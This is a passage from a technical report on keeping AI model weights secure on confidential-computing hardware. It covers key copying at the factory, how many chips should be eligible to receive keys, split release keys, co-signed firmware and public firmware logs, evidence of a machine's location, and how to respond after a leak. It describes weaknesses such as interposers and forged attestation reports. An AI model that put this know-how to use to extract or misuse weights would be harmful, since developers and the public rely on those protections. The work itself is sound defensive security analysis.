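Inspecting a chip can show how it stores its device's secret key, and perhaps that it can generate the key itself, but not that nobody kept a copy. The appendix lists secure key generation as a challenge but offers no remedy. This is probably the most important challenge here, because a copied key defeats the list of approved chips, the measurements and the jointly made reference values all at once. To prevent copying, the two sides would have to watch the keys being made, or have the chips generate them after delivery with both sides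 present. Dividing the signing authority, such as by requiring signatures from both sides, would not undo a copy made at the factory.

China could instead keep its weights on its own chips, which would protect them from an order to Nvidia. Baker and colleagues name Huawei among the companies that have built or announced confidential computing for AI chips. But the United States would then have to accept attestation reports that depend on a Chinese company's keys. Baker and colleagues favour adding separate monitoring devices that both sides have vetted, along with whistleblower programmes and staff interviews, none of which rely on the AI chip's designer. These measures could expose a false declaration about what a data centre is running, but they offer much less protection to weights that are already unencrypted inside a rival's chip.

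## Limiting what one broken chip or one signing key can release

A key holder can decide how many chips may receive the key to the weights and how many separate parties a thief would have to deceive to get it, though it can't prevent a researcher from breaking into a chip or a government from giving orders to the chip's vendor.

### Fewer eligible chips

When chips share one key, obtaining it from any one of them is enough to lose the weights. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that someone breaks into any given chip and obtains the key while the model is still valuable. This figure is invented, because nobody has published a real one. If the breaks are independent, the chance of at least one among N chips is 1 − 0.9999^N, which is about 63% for 10,000 chips and about 1% for 100.

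N is the number of chips that the policy would accept, which can be far larger than the number running the model. If a developer's customers use 100 GPUs but its policy accepts any genuine H100, N is at least 1.5 million, assuming the estimate of Nvidia's 2024 shipments is right. If thieves can break 1 in 10,000 chips, they would break about 150 of these. Accepting only a list of the 100 GPUs in use requires only some record-keeping and reduces the chance of a leak from near certainty to 1%.

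Shortening the list below the number of chips in use reduces capacity. If each copy of a model fills five H100s, 100 GPUs hold at most 20 copies. A shorter list also doesn't protect against flaws that all the chips share, such as a mistake in the boot ROM. If there is a further 1 in 100 chance of a shared flaw, the total risk is about 64% for 10,000 chips, 2% for 100 and 1.1% for 10, so shortening the list below about 100 chips gains little.

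As in the grace-period example, treating breaks as independent accidents leaves out dishonest hosts. Placing 100 GPUs with a host the developer distrusts may be riskier than placing 10,000 in a large cloud.

### When a second check helps

Suppose the key holder also requires evidence from a second source, and a thief who has already broken a chip can get past that check one time in 100. The chance per chip then falls from one in 10,000 to one in a million, and the total risk across 10,000 chips falls to about 1%, the same as if the list had been cut to 100 chips without the second check.

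This holds only if breaking the chip doesn't make the second check easier to beat. The last column of the table assumes that half of the thieves who get past the first check also get past the second.

| Eligible chips | One check | Independent second check, beaten 1 time in 100 | Second check, beaten half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.01% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.1% | 4.9% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1% | 39% |

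Two checks by the same vendor belong in the last column, or do worse, because one failure can defeat both. Intel's SGX and TDX reports both depend on one Intel program, so an attacker who extracts a single key can forge both. AMD used the same faulty microcode check in five generations of processors. A government order to a company can cover everything it signs.

Checks by different vendors can also fail together. TEE.fail used a borrowed Nvidia attestation report to show that the GPU check added almost nothing once the processor check had failed. Before counting a second check as extra protection, a key holder should ask what else a thief would need after beating the first.

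### Separate keys for each site

A developer can encrypt the weights under a different key for each customer or site. A thief who copies the encrypted files from one site and breaks a chip at another then gets a key that doesn't open those files. The developer can also cut off one site without changing anything elsewhere, and can trace a leaked key to the site it came from.

Separate keys don't change the 63%, however, because the weights inside each encrypted copy are identical. A host that extracts its own site's key has the whole model. Giving each site only the models it runs, and a new key for each new version, limits the loss further.

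The developer has to encrypt the weights themselves with new block keys for each site. With a file format like CryptoTensors, it is easy to give each site a different master key and leave the separately encrypted blocks unchanged. The block keys are then the same everywhere, so a thief who reads them out of memory at one site can open the files from any other.

### A key split between release services

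With a single release service, one corrupt administrator or one software bug can leak the key. The developer can instead split the key into shares and give each share to a different service. With two services, the first gets a random number as long as the key, and the second gets the exclusive-or (a bit-by-bit combination) of that number and the key. Each share alone looks like random noise, but taking the exclusive-or of the two restores the key.

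The usual way to let any two of three services recover a key is a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. The developer picks a line with a random slope that crosses the vertical axis at the value of the key, and gives each service a different point on it. Any two points determine the line, and therefore the key. Real systems use whole numbers modulo a large prime, so that a single point leaves every possible key equally likely.

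The loader sends its evidence to each service, which checks it and encrypts its share to the public key in the attestation report. The loader then combines the shares inside the TEE. If each service is unavailable 0.1% of the time, a release that needs both of two services fails about 0.2% of the time. Requiring any two of three services cuts this to about 0.0003%, but any two operators could then collude.

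Splitting the key into shares protects it while the services hold them. The whole key still exists where the developer generated it, so the developer has to keep that copy offline or destroy it. It also exists in the loader's memory, where a host with an interposer might reach it. If every service runs the same verifier with the same rules, an attacker can use one forged report to get a share from each of them.

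The services should therefore check different things. One could verify the chips' reports, another could check the evidence of location, and a third could require a person to approve any machine it hasn't seen before. They should also run different code on different companies' infrastructure, or an intruder may get into all of them in the same way.

### Firmware with two signatures

The same idea can limit a vendor's firmware signing key, if the chip requires a second signature from someone else. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* is a specification for an open-source root of trust that chip makers build into data-centre processors and accelerators. Both the vendor and the chip's owner must sign Caliptra's firmware.

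Chips can optionally store a hash of the owner's public key in fuses, which makes Caliptra reject any image that this owner hasn't signed. Without the stored hash, the chip accepts whichever owner key arrives with the firmware, so a thief who has the vendor's key can add his own owner signature to an altered image and run it. He can't hide the new owner key, because Caliptra mixes it into the secret from which it derives its attestation keys and lists its hash in a certificate. A key holder that compares this hash with the expected one will reject the chip.

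The "owner" in this design is normally whoever bought the chip. When that is a cloud provider, its signature is a useful second obstacle to its own staff or an outside thief. If the developer is worried about the host itself, the second signature doesn't help when the host holds the owner's key. It helps only if the developer buys the accelerators and places them with the customer, or if someone trusted by both developer and customer holds the key.

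A second signer also has to check the firmware before signing it. If the owner signs every official release on the day it comes out, the second signature only confirms where the firmware came from, and won't stop a leak the vendor put there. The owner could wait and compare its copy with other customers' copies, which would expose firmware made for one target but not a leak sent to everyone.

### Public logs of signed firmware

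A public log makes that comparison systematic. The vendor adds the hash of every firmware image it signs to a list that anyone can read and nobody can edit undetected. Each entry feeds into a tree of hashes with a single value at the top, so changing an old entry changes the top value. Proving that an image is in a log of a million entries takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. Chrome and Safari already require evidence that website certificates have been logged.

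A log lets a key holder refuse any firmware that isn't listed. A thief with the firmware signing key, or a government that wants special firmware for one customer's GPUs, must either publish the image's hash or fail the check. Publishing the hash would let the vendor's engineers see an entry they hadn't made.

A log records a bad firmware image but doesn't block it, so it helps only if someone monitors it. The log's operator could show one version to the victim and another to everyone else, so outside witnesses need to compare the root hashes they receive. If the vendor keeps the firmware secret, outsiders see only a new hash and can't tell a bug fix from a backdoor. Key holders whose vendor keeps no log can get part of the benefit by pooling the reference values they have each archived.

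Caliptra also keeps a private record of this kind inside the chip. Caliptra's firmware can be updated without a restart, so a host could run a flawed version for an hour and then replace it. To expose this, Caliptra adds every version to a cumulative measurement, which a verifier can check against a list of the versions that have run. But the record goes back only to the last time the chip powered up, so a host can clear it by turning the chip off and on.

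### Secrets added after the factory

A second signature or a log doesn't help if the vendor kept a copy of a chip's factory secret. The owner can address this by adding a secret that the vendor never had.

Caliptra has two 16-byte slots of one-time fuses, which the owner can have the chip fill with random data after delivery. The chip then has a new identity that depends, in effect, on H(S₀, E), where S₀ is the factory secret, E is the added data and H is a one-way function. Someone who copied S₀ at the factory doesn't know E, so they can't calculate the new identity.

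The first registration of the new identity is vulnerable because the chip certifies that identity with its factory identity, and a thief who has S₀ can do the same for an identity of his own. CHIPS Alliance therefore tells owners to make registration resistant to an attacker on the network, and afterwards not to accept another new identity for that chip based only on the factory identity's certification. The safest approach is to register each chip over a direct connection before it goes to the host.

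The added secret, E, protects only against past copying. It is stored in fuses beside S₀, so an attacker who later breaks into the chip may get both, and CHIPS Alliance warns that someone could read them while a chip is away for repair. The design has no revocation service for the new identities, so owners must keep their own list of revoked ones. The factory secret may also exist outside the chip, because the specification allows the chip to generate it, an outside machine to supply it, or a combination of the two. A key holder still has to ask the vendor which method it used. The specification also does not cover factory security.

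OpenTitan, an open-source security chip design, instead divides control between the chip's maker and its owner. According to OpenTitan's *Identities and Root Keys*, the maker signs the first updatable firmware, and the owner signs the bootloader and everything after it. The owner's identity depends on a seed that changes with ownership. OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer* states that the chip generates a new random secret when either the previous owner or the maker authorises a transfer. A maker under orders could therefore transfer a chip to a new owner, but the chip's identity would change, and a key holder with a list of known chip identities would notice.

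OpenTitan doesn't exclude the maker completely. Some versions rely on the maker's firmware, rather than hardware, to hide the owner's seed from later software. If the maker had also kept a chip's root secret and had access to that particular chip, it could load firmware that reads the seed, restore the approved firmware, and then calculate the owner's identity elsewhere.

Both designs have published code that outsiders can check for mistakes, unlike Nvidia's. Outsiders can't tell from that code whether a finished chip matches it, and Caliptra's threat model excludes attacks that open the chip's package.

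### Evidence of where a machine is

An interposer attack requires physical access to the machine, so a key holder may want evidence that the machine is in a guarded data centre. An attestation report doesn't provide this. *Proof of Cloud* obtains the evidence from the cloud provider through the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip in the server that signs measurements with its own key. The provider certifies that the TPM is in one of its data centres. The key holder still needs evidence that the TPM and the confidential virtual machine are in the same server. When a customer rents the whole server, the procedure for showing this is as follows.

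1. The server starts under Intel's Trusted Execution Technology, which records measurements of the firmware and the host's software in the TPM.
2. The TPM creates a signing key and locks it to those measurements, so the key works only while the server runs the approved software.
3. The confidential virtual machine puts a hash of the TPM's public key in its own attestation report.
4. The verifier sends a random number and receives a report from the processor and a signed statement from the TPM. It checks both signatures, the hash and the random number, and compares the start-up measurements that appear in both.

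If someone runs the virtual machine in a basement and relays its TPM requests to a real cloud server, the processor's report will name the wrong TPM key, according to *Mind the Gap*, a post by Flashbots, the blockchain company that helped develop the design. Time limits on the answers also make long relays detectable.

The design's security proof assumes that nobody can forge a processor's signature, but key holders most need protection from interposer attacks, which make such forgery possible. A thief with a key from his own processor could write a report naming any TPM, then rent a cloud server to supply the TPM's half of the evidence. To prevent this, the cloud provider would have to publish which processor shares a server with which TPM. The two halves are also not fully independent, because Intel makes both the TEE and the start-up technology that the TPM relies on.

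In ordinary cloud virtual machines, the provider runs the TPM as software, so the evidence is only as trustworthy as the provider. The team built its prototype on Google Cloud with Intel TDX. AMD's processors lack the running measurements that the comparison needs.

#### Intel's ownership statements

Intel's simpler proposal, described in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), is a signed statement that a particular server belongs to a named owner, such as a cloud company. Each server generates an identifier when it first starts, and the hardware includes that identifier in its reports. The owner signs a statement for every identifier in its inventory, and the verifier checks whether the reported identifier matches one of those statements. If Intel's certificate fixes the identifier, a thief can't use a key from his own processor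 to claim a cloud server's identity.

The statement doesn't cover the host's software, and it relies on the provider to reset a server before selling it, which gives the server a new identifier. Flashbots notes that a stolen server that hasn't been reset keeps its old identifier and continues to pass until the statement expires or the provider withdraws it. *Mind the Gap*, a 2026 workshop paper by Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, describes a dishonest operator who takes an endorsed machine out of the building while its records stay valid. Flashbots knew of no date for deployment.

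#### Lists that other people keep

An alliance of blockchain companies keeps its own list of servers. According to one member's promotional page, also called *Proof of Cloud*, members visit data centres, check each server and record its hardware identifier and location. zkVerify (2025), another member, reported that the first round of checks covered five machines at the hosting companies OVH and Leaseweb.

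Whoever keeps such a list decides which machines receive secrets. A key holder that relies on it has to trust the members to have inspected the right machine, to notice when someone moves it, and to refuse an operator who is also a friend or a paying member. The members are small companies with less to lose than a large cloud provider. Requiring several members to sign each entry helps if they inspect the machine separately.

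The objection also applies to cloud providers' lists, but a key holder who uses a cloud provider already trusts it not to open its servers. A signed statement at least identifies a company the key holder can sue. If the host is the adversary, the key holder can't rely on the host's own certificate and has to send an inspector or keep its own list.

#### Timing the answer

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes another way to establish a chip's rough location, by timing its replies to servers around the world. Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within one millisecond is at most 150 km from the server. The method needs no certificate from the building's owner, but it can't distinguish a data centre from a garage across the street. It also fails if a thief extracts the chip's private key, because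 the thief can then answer from any computer near the server, as Scher and Thiergart acknowledge.

The TPM design and Intel's statements both locate the server's processor, not the GPU attached to it.

### After a leak

A key release can't be undone. Anyone who has read the key can copy it, and the developer can't verify that every copy has been deleted. Changing the key protects files encrypted afterwards, but old copies of the files still open with the old key. Some release services issue keys that expire after a few hours, so the loader must request the key again. On an honest host, this limits how long an approved machine keeps running after the developer withdraws approval, but a host that has already broken the TEE can keep the key past its expiry.

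A developer can still do a good deal once it suspects that a chip or a vendor's key has failed.

1. Stop releases to every chip that the failure could affect, before establishing which ones it did affect. Machines already running the model will continue until they restart or their keys expire.
2. Keep the stored reports and list every release since the failure first became exploitable. This may be months before anyone disclosed it.
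3. Decide whether the thief could have had both the key and the encrypted files. If only the key leaked, and the developer is confident that nobody has copied the files, it can encrypt the weights under a new key and delete the old files. A customer that hosted the model had the files, so this exception never covers the customer itself.
4. Otherwise, treat the weights as lost. Assume that somebody is running the model without monitoring and has trained it to stop refusing requests. Plan for misuse of that model, and tell the authorities if its capabilities are dangerous.
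5. Tell the chip vendor and other developers that release keys to the same machines. The vendor can revoke the certificates, and the others may not know.
6. Withhold the next model from the affected chips, and encrypt it under keys unrelated to the old ones. Anything encrypted in advance to a leaked chip key needs replacing as well.

At the third step, a developer will be tempted to persuade itself that the weights are safe, because a theft of this kind may leave no trace and admitting the loss is expensive. It would be better to write down beforehand when the weights will count as lost. A reasonable criterion is that a host had both a motive and the means to steal them, even if there is no evidence that it did.

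If the developer makes later versions of a stolen model by training the same weights further, the thief already has most of what went into them. Tighter rules therefore help most with a model the developer has trained from scratch.

### Sharing the decision between states

Two rival states that agree to test each other's models could split a release key between them. Each would run a release service at home, with its own verifier and its own copy of the approved software list. The weights could be decrypted only on a machine that both services approved, so neither state could substitute its own software without the other noticing.

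Each state would still have to trust the chip's maker, which is harder for China if the maker is American. Requiring both states to sign firmware would limit what the maker could load. Each state could also fill one of the two slots in Caliptra's fuses with both sides present, although CHIPS Alliance doesn't propose this. A copy of the chip's secrets kept at the factory would then not be enough to impersonate the chip. However, neither state can fully inspect the chip.

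They would also have to trust the building, since the state controlling it could attach an interposer. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing AI chips can resist a well-resourced state, and suggest using data centres that both sides consider secure, with inspectors and cameras. They note that physical access can often replace technology that isn't ready. Counting chips and installing cameras could begin immediately if governments agreed to admit inspectors.

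A split key can protect one state's weights from the other, but it is much weaker at stopping a state from using its own model. Training leaves the weights unencrypted in the trainer's machines, and a state that has them can run them anywhere without its rival's share of the key. The rival's share would restrict that state only if training took place in hardware that both sides check and that never releases the weights unencrypted, and if the rival could detect secret training elsewhere.

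Requiring both shares also gives each state a veto, since either could refuse its share for reasons unrelated to the agreement and prevent the other's model from restarting. Baker and colleagues advise caution about verification tools that can also be used for enforcement, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Adding a third service in a neutral country and requiring only two of the three shares would remove the veto, but each state would have to accept that the neutral country and the other state could together release its weights.
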